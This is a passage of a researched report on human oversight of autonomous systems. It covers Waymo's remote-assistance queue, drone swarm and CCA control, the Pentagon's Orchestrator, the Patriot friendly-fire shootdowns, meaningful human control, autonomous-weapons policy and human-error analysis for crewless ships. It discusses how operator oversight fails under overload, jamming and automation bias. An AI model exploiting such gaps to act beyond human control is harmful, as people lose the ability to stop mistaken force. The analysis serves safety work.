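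Waymo has not published how many requests its agents received or how long the cars waited, so outsiders cannot closely compare the event with the hypothetical queue. A queue on that scale is plausible, though, because if all 829 cars had asked a one-minute question at once and 70 agents had done nothing else, the last car would have waited about 11 minutes. But a queue that formed at about 5 pm cannot explain the car outside the substation at 2.20 pm.

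Emergency dispatchers also had to wait to reach Waymo by telephone. Between about 3 and 8 pm, the city's dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. According to the county's transport authority, SFCTA, Waymo said at a later hearing that the surge in requests had slowed answers on the hotline as well as delaying its cars. The surge that left cars blocking ambulances therefore also delayed the dispatchers trying to report them. Dispatchers had also struggled to get through during an emergency in June 2025, so the hotline already needed more protected capacity before the power cut.

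The delays did so much harm partly because of where the cars were waiting. Fortune (2025) reported that some had stopped in the middle of junctions. Smith observed in a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society that some robotaxis also blocked others. Clearing such a jam may require moving one particular car first, and agents who take single-car requests in order of arrival may not know which one.

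Waymo has since introduced an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. These changes are a better remedy than hiring more agents, because handling 300 one-minute requests a minute would take at least 300 people, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day.

When the cars ask fewer questions, people also check fewer of their decisions. Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small. It does not say how many of the 7,000 crossings an agent had approved, so that total is weak evidence of how well the cars manage without an agent. The new tools are also specific to power cuts. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should demand proof that the cars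 can cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could damage roads and phone networks at the same time, leaving cars with many different reasons to ask for help and perhaps no way to do so.

### Calling a play

Another way to increase fan-out is to let the operator give one order to several machines. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman developed this into an approach called Playbook, after the rehearsed moves that a sports captain can call by name without telling each player where to run.

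An operator might give the command "search this area". The software already has an outline of the plan: choose the vehicles, divide up the area, travel there, search and report. The operator can leave all of this to the software or make some of the decisions, such as choosing the drones, ruling out a route or setting a deadline. The software then fills in the rest and should warn the operator if it can't follow all the instructions. Unlike with a fixed level of automation, the operator decides how much to delegate each time.

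In 2005 Parasuraman, Miller and colleagues published three experiments in which people used a simple Playbook to play capture the flag with up eight simulated robots. When the opponent switched unpredictably between attack and defence, people won more often and finished games sooner if they could use named plays. They did best when they could combine plays with direct control of individual robots, although this slightly increased their workload. In the third experiment, flexible control was better than more restricted versions when people had four robots but not when they had eight, perhaps because they had too little time to choose between ways of intervening.

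Real aircraft already respond to orders of this kind. In a test described in The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026), a fighter pilot ordered an uncrewed jet to fly combat air patrols and carry out simulated engagements, as well as to change its waypoints.

A play is quick to call because its name leaves out many details, but the operator may not know how the software has filled them in. Voshell, Tittle and Roth (2016), in *Multi-Level Human-Autonomy Teams for Distributed Mission Management*, warn designers of pilots' displays about automation that becomes "strong and silent". Their remedy, much like that of coactive design, is a display that lets the pilot see what the automation plans to do and redirect it. The paper presents a concept and a plan for testing it, but no evidence yet that such displays work.

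### Treating a swarm as one machine

An operator can also control a whole swarm as a single unit, giving it a destination or an area to cover while the drones coordinate among themselves. Interaction time then hardly depends on the number of drones. Under the fan-out formula, one person could therefore control a hundred drones as easily as ten, but would be overseeing a single plan rather than each drone.

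The largest trial took place in 2021, in the final field exercise of a swarm programme run by the US research agency DARPA. Julie Adams, Joshua Hamell and Phillip Walker reported in 2023 that one commander had successfully deployed a swarm of 100 air and ground robots at an army training site. The commander's estimated workload often exceeded the overload threshold. Completing the missions does not show how many individual failures the commander noticed.

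The Pentagon's first "Swarm Forge" experiment, in January 2026, was much smaller. *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (Breaking Defense, 2026) describes a video in which one operator designated the targets and left the details to the software. A lead drone and three attack drones then hit three simulated tanks almost simultaneously. The attack took seconds, so the operator's best chance to prevent a mistake was before the attack began.

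Controlling a swarm as a unit makes individual faults hard to see. If a display shows only the average position of 100 drones, and three of them drift 200 metres off course in the same direction, the average moves by only 6 metres. Those three could be over a road or a village while the swarm appears to be in the right place.

An operator who sees three drones stray from a swarm of 100 may have no way to correct them. An order to the swarm moves all 100, and an order to a single drone may also disturb the other 97 if they are adjusting to their neighbours. A swarm also needs time to settle after each instruction. In 2012 Phillip Walker and colleagues showed that an operator can sometimes get a better result by waiting before giving the next order, an effect they called neglect benevolence. This makes oversight harder, because the operator has to decide whether to step in, and a swarm that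 is still settling can look much like one that is going wrong.

Designers can restore some of this lost control. The display could highlight any drone that is far from its planned position, and a command could let the operator remove one drone from the group and send it home. But if 20 drones stray at once, the operator must again handle them one at a time while the rest queue, probably with less practice than before.

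### Fighter pilots and uncrewed wingmen

The US Air Force is buying uncrewed jets called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) to fly with its crewed fighters. It expects them to enter service around the end of the decade and wants at least 500 by 2032. The person overseeing them will usually be flying an aircraft too.

In early October 2026, the pilot of an F-22 fighter directed a collaborative combat aircraft, the YFQ-44A drone, in flight for the first time. D'Urso (2026) reports in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* that the pilot gave "high-level tactical directives" and the drone's software carried them out through manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The test showed that the link and the division of work between pilot and software could function, but because it used only one drone, it could not show how many a pilot can manage.

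Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that in November, Shield AI software flew several CCAs together and had them carry out long-range air combat tactics. Drones that keep their own formation need fewer instructions, but the pilot still has to know whether they are all attempting the right thing.

The Air Force has not made clear how many CCAs it expects one person to handle. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, notes that past suggestions range from three drones per crewed fighter to eight. The fan-out formula gives a rough idea of what those ratios demand. If each instruction takes 15 seconds and a pilot can spare 20% of the time for drones, the pilot can attend to each of three drones only every 3 minutes and 45 seconds, and to each of eight only every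 10 minutes, which is a long time in air combat. The drones will also be facing the same enemy, so they are likely to need attention at the same time, when the pilot is busiest.

Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition official, said at a conference in December 2026 that the mental load was already overwhelming military operators in general. He thought the Air Force risked "drowning people in the data" with CCAs once it had connected everything. He wants the pilot's decisions to be largely intuitive, and compared the ideal interface to a phone, which is very complex inside but simple to use.

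The comparison with a phone is useful up to a point. A phone is simple because its owner rarely has to check what it is doing, whereas a pilot may have to decide within seconds whether a drone has misinterpreted an order. A display can leave out most of the drones' sensor data, but it has to show whatever would reveal that mistake. Cropsey also wants pilots to make decisions faster, which leaves less time for checking. How much a person has to understand before a drone may use a weapon is a separate and harder question.

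### The Pentagon's Orchestrator

While Cropsey was warning about overload, another part of the Pentagon was promising to reduce it. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, launched the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge with the Navy and a military drone group, offering up to $100 million in prizes. DIU (2026) describes software that would turn a commander's spoken, typed or touch instructions into orders for a whole fleet. Breaking Defense gives "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left" as an example of a command the software must handle. The software is meant to let someone without special training direct air, ground and water vehicles together.

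In November the Pentagon announced that the programme had advanced. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) quotes Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL and chief operating officer of the Pentagon's Project Agincourt, as saying that the new capabilities "cut operator workload". The announcement gives no measurements, and the Pentagon will publish results only when the challenge is complete.

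The claim is believable for giving orders, since saying a sentence is quicker than programming five boats separately and leaves the operator's hands and eyes free. But Cropsey was talking mainly about the information coming back from the drones, which spoken orders don't reduce. Easier orders may even increase it, if commanders respond by giving each operator more vehicles.

The 2008 drone experiment suggests that the gain from better software could be small. Halving both the time spent dealing with each problem and the time in the queue would have cut total waiting by only about 15%, because most of the waiting came from problems that nobody had noticed.

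Plain-language commands can also introduce errors. Another of the sample commands tells vehicles to hold position "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The software has to determine what counts as a threat and what the vehicles should do if one crosses. An operator who interprets the command differently may not find out until something crosses the line. Several people familiar with the contest told Bloomberg that generative AI should be limited to translating orders, with humans firmly in the loop, according to DroneDJ (2026). That limit reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because the software can still mistranslate an order. The software could repeat its interpretation and show it on a map before anything moves, though this would take up some of the time saved.

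The Pentagon's guidance to companies requires the software to work when the radio link is intermittent, and to show operators accurately what they can still reach and what the vehicles are doing by themselves, "preventing false assumptions of control". This requirement is valuable because an operator who has lost contact with three of ten boats is temporarily supervising seven, and needs to know what the other three will do in the meantime.

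For a mixed fleet, the number of vehicles per operator is a poor measure of success. Suppose a boat needs 1 minute of attention in every 20 and a drone needs 1 minute in every 5. Five boats and two drones would take 65% of an operator's time, just under the 70% at which performance starts to suffer. A third drone would raise this to 85%, while a sixth boat would raise it only to 70%. When the Pentagon publishes its results, the more informative figures will be how long operators took to notice a fault that a vehicle had not reported, and how much longer they took when several vehicles had such faults at once.

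## How does oversight change when the system can use force?

A robotaxi or survey boat that cannot reliably identify what is around it can usually stop or keep clear while someone works out what to do. A weapon has a similar default, which is to hold fire, but that is dangerous if an enemy missile is approaching. The people in charge may have only seconds to decide, and someone can die if they fire when they shouldn't or hold fire when they should shoot.

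An enemy also tries to cause the system's errors. Suppose a drone's software mistakes a decoy for a real missile launcher in 1 test out of 1,000, because only one of the test decoys had a heater inside. An enemy who discovers this can put a heater in every decoy, which raises the failure rate from 0.1% to nearly 100%. The enemy can also jam the radio link, so that the operator loses contact just when the software is most likely to be wrong.

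The laws of war require the people who plan and decide on attacks to check that a target is military, weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that they were mistaken. A weapon cannot be tried in court for a mistake, so a person has to know enough to make these judgements.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew. Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptor missiles at them. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes a semi-automatic mode, in which the system fires only if an operator authorises the launch, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it.

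Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates much lower, among many other aircraft. The Army first fielded Patriot in 1984 with guidance not to use automatic mode. That guidance changed after Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi ballistic missiles in 1991.

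#### The Tornado

The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Tornado's descent path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered many such missiles from around the world. The RAF inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

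Friendly aircraft are supposed to identify themselves by answering a coded radio signal. The Tornado did not answer, most likely because of a power failure that its cockpit instruments didn't show. The crew had no reason to follow the procedure for flying without working identification equipment. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. Because its communications equipment was still on its way from the US, the battery could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

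The Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Patriot displays its computers' conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. An icon like this shows the operator what the software has concluded, but not that a landing jet would fit the same criteria.

The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the RAF inquiry. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than 10 seconds, perhaps because he counts a different part of the sequence. If the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and waiting could have killed them if the target had been a missile. The American investigation concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules (U.S.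 Department of Defense, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

The British summary says that the crew launched the missile, while Hawley attributes both shootdowns to automatic mode. It probably made little difference whether the crew approved the launch or failed to veto it, because in either case an operator needs a reason to think the machine is wrong. The symbol and the missing reply agreed with each other, so nothing in front of this crew contradicted the machine, unlike in most cases of automation bias. The battery lacked the second code and the wider picture of the airspace, either of which might have given the crew a reason to doubt.

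#### The F/A-18

Commanders then added a human check. They left batteries in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, so Patriot could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, making a launcher ready may have caused the system to fire.

According to US Central Command's summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), operators at two batteries and a command centre mistook a Navy F/A-18 for a missile. One battery near Karbala reported an incoming missile, and the command centre also labelled the track a missile. A second battery, closer to the front, then concluded that the missile was heading for it. Each report made the operators at the other sites more confident, and the command centre ordered two launches. The summary does not explain how the operators came to misidentify the jet.

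In Hawley's version, radar interference had created a false track and there was no missile. The officer in charge ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. He either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor's own seeker, which was searching for a ballistic missile, found the F/A-18. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

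If Hawley is right, this was mode confusion, which is also one explanation of the Air Inter crash. In both versions, the agreement between the three sites was weak evidence because they used the same kind of system and shared their conclusions with each other.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, and Central Command later announced that nobody would be disciplined.

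#### Why the crews were a weak safeguard

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted some 41,000 coalition flights during the 30 days of fighting, but only nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. Patriot shot down only one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 flights, but two of the 11 engagements by US batteries, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. When enemy missiles are this rare compared with friendly flights, even very accurate software needs another check before it fires.

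The board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for the conditions in Iraq. It recommended giving operators more control, which would mean changing the software, displays and training.

Tests before the war had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft and missiles. According to Hawley, its developers never fully fixed this and the crews' training did not cover it. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the errors, but never tested whether they could. Army investigators criticised the training as "rote drills". Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that an Army briefing found some of the skills officers needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied" after 12 years of training that concentrated on ballistic missiles.

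The U.S. Army said in December 2004 that it had improved Patriot's hardware, software and procedures. But Hawley reports that mistakes like those of 2003 were still far too common when the Army tested a later version of the software.

An order to stop is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. In December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the ship had not helped plan that day's air strikes, and that its crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The crew were also dealing with a volley of drones and cruise missiles that had come earlier than expected, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

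### Where can human judgement enter?

People can influence a weapon's behaviour long before it fires. The table uses the example of an armed drone searching a valley for missile launchers.

| Point | What a person decides | What they must know | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design limits | Which targets, places and times to rule out | How the sensors can fail, including against decoys | The limits still apply if the drone can check them itself |
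| Mission approval | Whether to send the drone to this valley today | Who else is there, and how long that will stay true | The approval stands and nobody can withdraw it |
| Target approval | Whether to attack this launcher | What the drone has detected and what is near the target now | No approval arrives, so the drone has to hold fire |
| Veto during action | Whether to stop an attack that has begun | That something is wrong, while there is still time to act | Nobody can object, so the attack goes ahead |
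| Review afterwards | What to change and who should answer for it | What the drone detected and what each person saw | The records may be destroyed with the drone |

Design limits hold up best against jamming, but they are crude and depend on the drone's own sensors. For example, an enemy who transmits false GPS signals can make a drone calculate that it is still inside its permitted area when it has left. Mission approval allows time for thought, but the approver has to predict conditions that they won't be able to check later. People who review a mission afterwards have the most time and information, but they can only prevent future mistakes.

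Target approval and a veto look similar while the link to the operator works, but they have opposite effects when it fails. Suppose a drone proposes 1,000 attacks, 50 of them mistaken. The operator catches 60% of the mistakes they see and never rejects a correct target. Jamming cuts the link for 30% of the proposals.

| | Correct attacks | Mistaken attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Operator must approve each target | 665 | 14 |
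| Operator can veto each target | 950 | 29 |

The veto doubles the number of mistaken attacks, but requiring approval prevents 285 correct ones. The veto might be worth the extra mistakes if those 285 targets were missiles about to hit a town, but almost certainly not if they were parked lorries that the drone could attack tomorrow. The real difference in mistakes could be larger, because an enemy can use jamming and decoys at the same time.

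A designer could also give the operator a veto but have the drone hold fire whenever the link is down. With an attentive operator, this gives the same result as target approval. But if the operator is busy or looking away, the drone can fire without anyone having reviewed the target.

Jamming gives armed forces a reason to use weapons that don't depend on a radio link. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) discusses one such weapon, a Russian munition called the V2U. When a weapon operates without a link, nearly all human judgement has to come before launch.

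### Meaningful human control

Many people who want limits on autonomous weapons ask for meaningful human control, the requirement that people understand and influence a system enough to answer for what it does. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined the idea more exactly in 2018, basing it on two conditions.

To meet the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that matter for those reasons, but nobody has to be watching it while it operates. For example, if a commander would not attack a launcher with civilians beside it, the weapon should behave differently when civilians are there.

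The tracing condition requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one of the people who design or use it. That person must understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and recognise that others can justifiably hold them responsible for those effects.

To meet the tracking condition, a design team has to turn the commander's reasons into criteria that the weapon can check. For the drone in the valley, these criteria might include the type of target, the area, the time, and whether people are nearby. The drone has to hold fire when it can't determine whether a criterion is met, and the team has to show that this works against decoys and jamming. Some reasons depend on facts that no sensor can detect, such as a truce. For these, the drone needs either a working link or an approval that expires.

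To meet the tracing condition, the armed force has to name the person who approves each mission. It has to tell that person about the known failures from testing as well as the successes, and give them the time and authority to refuse. The approval screen should list the assumptions behind the approval, and the system should record what the person saw.

#### Approval four hours in advance

Suppose an officer approves the drone's mission at 6 am, after reconnaissance has found launchers in the valley and no civilians. At 8, jamming cuts the officer's link to the drone. By 9, families fleeing the fighting have camped beside one of the launchers. At 10, the drone correctly identifies that launcher and attacks it.

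This fails the tracking condition because the drone attacked with civilians present, although their absence was one of the officer's reasons for approving the attack. It might still meet the tracing condition if the officer knew that the drone could not detect civilians and accepted responsibility for the risk. The officer could then be held accountable for the families' deaths, but this would not have prevented them.

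Having the drone check for people near the target would help if its sensors could do this reliably. An expiry time limits the risk from changes that the drone can't detect. If there is a 5% chance in each hour that something important changes, the chance of such a change within four hours is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. An officer who would accept no more than 5% should make the approval expire after an hour. An hour's limit might rule out the mission if the flight takes longer.

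An early approval isn't always a problem. A ship's captain who turns on automatic missile defence in an empty stretch of sea at 6 o'clock may have the same reasons to keep it on at 10, and can turn it off if an airliner approaches.

Patriot failed both the tracking and tracing conditions in 2003. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles did not reflect the threat its commanders faced, so the system did not track their reasons. The people who knew that it misclassified aircraft were not operating it, and the crews did not understand its faults well enough to meet the tracing condition.

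The two conditions help identify gaps like these but don't establish how much control is enough. Commanders, designers and the public may have different reasons, and the definition gives no simple rule for choosing between them. It also sets no limit on how often a weapon may fail to respond to those reasons before control stops being meaningful.

### What do the rules require?

The Pentagon's policy is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. As Tan notes, it distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected.

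The main requirement of the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons is that a weapon must allow its commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). A person does not have to approve each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the 2012 version, points out that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop". Instead, proposed autonomous weapons must pass a review by senior officials unless they qualify for an exemption. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 version added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the process, but no major new limits.

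One of the exemptions covers operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. This closely resembles Patriot's missile defence role.

People could exercise an "appropriate level" of judgement entirely while designing the system and approving the mission. Under this standard, the drone in the valley might be acceptable with good sensors and a short mission approval, and unacceptable without them. A rule that a person must approve each use of force would prohibit the drone in either case. This stricter rule is much easier to enforce because an inspector can check whether the weapon can fire without approval, while the "appropriate level" standard leaves far more to the discretion of the armed force that wants the weapon.

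The stricter rule might not have saved the Tornado, because a crew with the same symbol and the same training would probably have approved the launch. In 1988, the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The captain gave permission to fire based on wrong information. Members of the crew had reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, but the ship's own system had recorded that it was climbing.

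#### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, presidential memorandum NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (CSIS, *Defining Autonomy*). According to a Small Wars Journal summary (2026), the update should ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command.

US senator Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary in a letter about revisions to the existing directive that would shorten testing or limit human judgement. He noted that the directive requires weapons to work as intended, operate within geographic limits and allow people to terminate their use. The Office of Senator Gallego also asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire by autonomous systems.

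Armed forces and their suppliers may disagree about who sets the design limits. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded with coercive measures in February and March 2026. NSPM-11 calls for contracts that stop suppliers from disabling critical systems without federal approval. An armed force has good reason to want this, since a supplier that could switch off a weapon in battle would endanger its users. But the supplier may know more than anyone else about how its model fails.

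#### The British policy and the Geneva talks

The British policy, JSP 936, covers AI throughout defence, not only in weapons. The Ministry of Defence published the main part in November 2024. The policy makes named senior people responsible for the use of AI and requires teams to assess ethical risks throughout a system's life. In 2022, the ministry said that weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement" would be unacceptable.

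"Context-appropriate" is about as flexible as "appropriate", and neither country requires a person to approve each attack. The policies differ mainly in which systems they cover. The American directive covers weapons based on what they can do, whatever software they use. JSP 936, the British policy, covers systems that use AI, so it might not cover a weapon that selects targets by fixed rules, as Patriot did. But it also covers software that only recommends targets to a person, which can influence an attack just as much.

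No international treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that a growing number of countries want regulation or a ban on ethical grounds. Governments have discussed these weapons at UN talks in Geneva since 2014, and the US has generally preferred non-binding measures. A treaty could go further than either national policy by requiring a person to approve each attack, but it could change little if it adopted a flexible standard such as "appropriate".

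### Does close oversight cost lives?

Speed is the strongest reason for letting a weapon fire without approval. If 20 missiles arrive within a minute and an operator needs 10 seconds to approve each interception, the operator can approve only six. Hawley criticises Patriot, but he thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary against an attack like this.

Tight control also had a drawback in Iraq. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force insisted on approving every Patriot launch. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, and in Hawley's view the rule took Patriot out of action. Luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot down.

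This is a good argument for automatic defence during a missile attack, but not for leaving it on all the time. Iraq's nine missiles came over 30 days, among thousands of friendly flights. A commander could turn automatic mode on when an attack is likely and off when friendly aircraft are returning. Restricting it to ballistic missiles would not be enough, because Patriot classified its false or mistaken track on 2 April as a ballistic missile. A second sensor of a different type could confirm that a missile exists, but this would take a few seconds. Speed matters much less for the drone in the valley, since a parked launcher that isn't preparing to fire will often still be there in ten minutes.

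The opposite objection is that approval at machine speed is only nominal. Hawley writes that officials have considered Patriot to be under "positive human control" even when that meant little more than having somebody at the console. In his experience, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. *Meaning-less Human Control* uses air defence as its main case and examines the Patriot shootdowns alongside those of three airliners. Fighter pilots could face the same problem if they have to approve attacks by several uncrewed aircraft while flying their own.

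Even a hurried approval has some value, so some supporters of autonomy are wrong to conclude that the operator might as well be removed. A weapon that needs approval holds fire when its link fails, and an operator may still catch an obvious mistake, such as a target in the middle of a friendly base. Better communications and earlier detection can also give the operator more time.

When a decision must be made in seconds, commanders should not count the operator as a safeguard without evidence. If crews in realistic drills stop only 5 of 100 mistaken launches, the design limits and the mission approval have to guard against the other 95.

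## How can designers find and test for oversight problems before a system enters service?

The US Army never tested whether Patriot crews could catch the system's known errors. Design teams can look for oversight problems before a system enters service. Paper methods help them predict where operators will go wrong, even before anyone has built a screen. Simulator tests take longer to arrange, but they show what operators actually do when the machine fails.

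### From a drone crash to a ship's control room

Lynch (2025), *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, used several paper-based methods in turn to work out what operators would need in a control centre for crewless ships. Few such operators exist yet, so Lynch looked for lessons in the Watchkeeper drone's failed landing of June 2018. Thales partly funded the research, which took place at the University of Southampton.

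The drone did not detect the ground within the time allowed, so its automatic landing system aborted the landing and the drone began to climb for another attempt. An alert appeared on one of the crew's displays, but it was small and the pilots missed it. They were watching live video, which showed grass, and air traffic control had told them the drone had touched down. They concluded that it had landed and run off the runway, and one of them cut the engine. The drone fell from about 40 feet, glided across a road and hit a tree.

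Lynch and colleagues analysed this decision with the perceptual cycle model, which the psychologist Ulric Neisser proposed in 1976. In the model, information from the world activates a person's schema, a mental template built from past experience. The schema guides what the person does and looks for next, which brings in new information. The picture of grass and the controller's message activated the pilots' schema for a landed drone, so they had little reason to check whether it was climbing.

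The team drew the cycle once as it happened and once as it should have gone. In the second version, the pilots watch the landing display, see the alert and leave the engine running. The comparison draws attention to the control room as well as to the pilots. A small alert competed with live video for the pilots' attention, and the camera gave only a partial view because it faced backwards during landing to protect its lens. Training had not prepared the crew either. Watchkeeper's simulators could reproduce about 71 emergencies, while the system had 760 possible failures and alerts.

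An analyst who knows how an accident ended can easily overestimate how obvious the warning signs were. Lynch acknowledges this hindsight bias, and the later steps of the project are forward-looking instead.

#### Interviews about a survey voyage

Lynch interviewed 11 people about a crewless vessel surveying a stretch of coast. Seven had operated such vessels, and the other four knew them from development, trials or certification. Following the perceptual cycle, Lynch asked what experience they would draw on (schemas), what they would do (actions), and what information they would use (world). About 53% of the coded references were to information from the world, 32% to actions and 15% to schemas. Interviewees referred to display readings more than to anything else.

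Counts like these are a poor guide to importance. Only three references were about failing to act, but in one, an interviewee described people ignoring a warning because "it's always an alarm". Another interviewee recalled fishermen in canoes who had no radar reflectors or identification transmitters and were hard to tell apart from breaking waves.

The interviews led to principles for design and training. For example, the display should show when a sensor has stopped sending current data, and operators need practice in judging speed and distance through a camera. Answers to further questions about trust showed that relying on screens alone goes strongly against a mariner's training, so the display should let operators check one source of information against another.

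#### Predicting errors with SHERPA

Lynch then used training materials, design documents and observations of software tests to list everything an operator would have to do during the survey. Three specialists checked the list. It contained 421 operations, but only 55 of them (13%) would occur on a voyage that went to plan. (Lynch gives 15%, which does not match the counts.) Of these routine operations, 71% were checks, so the operator would mostly watch and do little else unless something went wrong.

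This list was the starting point for SHERPA, the Systematic Human Error Reduction and Prediction Approach. The analyst classifies each operation as an action, a check, a selection, or the retrieval or communication of information. Each type has its own list of possible errors, and the analyst decides which ones are credible, what they would lead to, and whether a later step could put them right. The analyst then rates each error's likelihood and criticality and proposes a remedy. One entry looks roughly like this:

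- **Operation:** check the water depth on a chart after the depth sensor fails
- **Type:** check
- **Possible error:** the operator omits the check
- **Criticality:** high
- **Remedy:** prompt the operator, and provide another source of depth information

Lynch identified 510 possible errors. The most common kind, with 166 cases, was omitting an action, such as taking manual control. In 89 cases the operator did the right thing to the wrong object, for example by changing the speed instead of the heading, and in 76 the operator left out a check. The ratings were as follows:

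| Criticality | Low likelihood | Medium likelihood | High likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 130 | 8 | 0 |
| Medium | 274 | 21 | 0 |
| High | 73 | 4 | 0 |

The likelihood ratings are probably too optimistic. They came from system documents written by specialists, and they put 94% of the errors in the lowest category. Many of these errors are missed checks, which become common when people monitor reliable automation for a long time. A team that used the ratings to decide which errors to ignore could leave out the most important ones. The criticality column, which lists 77 errors that could endanger the vessel, is a safer guide.

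Lynch set aside the errors that were low on both scales, sorted the rest into 46 groups, and proposed a remedy for each group. Some remedies are plainly good, such as separating the speed and heading controls and labelling them clearly. But about half include a prompt, and many others make an alert more noticeable. Each prompt makes sense by itself, but an operator who receives dozens may start to dismiss them all. SHERPA deals with one error at a time, so the analyst has to add up the interruptions separately.

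The interviews also show what the error analysis can miss. The proposed remedy for an operator who forgets to look for hazards on camera is a regular prompt to check all the feeds, but this does not help with a canoe that the camera barely shows. SHERPA also did not produce any errors for a lost radio link, one of the best-known risks of remote operation, because the vessel then stops or returns to a safe place by itself, leaving little for the operator to get wrong.

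#### Mapping who influences safety

To find out who else affects the safety of these ships, Lynch mapped 60 actors in the British system (organisations, roles and pieces of equipment), from the IMO down to the operator and the vessel, and linked those that influence each other. One measure of an actor's importance was its number of incoming and outgoing links divided by the number of other actors. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency, the British regulator, had 15 links, which divided by 59 gives a score of 0.25. Manufacturers scored 0.56, which suggested that industry had more influence than its regulator.

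Lynch then drew a possible future network with two more actors and 54 more links, and the regulator's score rose to 0.66. Most of the new links ran from regulators to other actors, so regulators' scores were bound to rise, and the increase does not show that regulation would help. The map of the existing system is more informative. The operator was among its most connected actors, and Lynch concluded that the system relied too heavily on the operator. The IMO's 2026 code has since filled part of the regulatory gap.

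#### The resulting framework

Lynch combined these methods into a user-centred framework with eight stages:

1. Establish the existing evidence.
2. Understand the task.
3. Understand the users and their field.
4. Analyse the stakeholders.
5. Develop a design concept.
6. Choose performance measures.
7. Test the design.
8. Repeat the process for new designs.

Seven specialists who worked on autonomous vessels reviewed a draft. Four wanted no changes, and three suggested small ones. One also said that this kind of human factors work "doesn't get done routinely", and others described projects that dropped it when time or money ran short. New versions of a design sometimes went against recommendations from an earlier analysis.

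Lynch did not carry out the stages for developing and testing a concept, so nobody knows yet whether a control room built from the project's well-organised predictions and remedies would reduce errors. The 77 high-criticality errors would be good failures to recreate in the first simulator test.

### Showing operators the limits of the work

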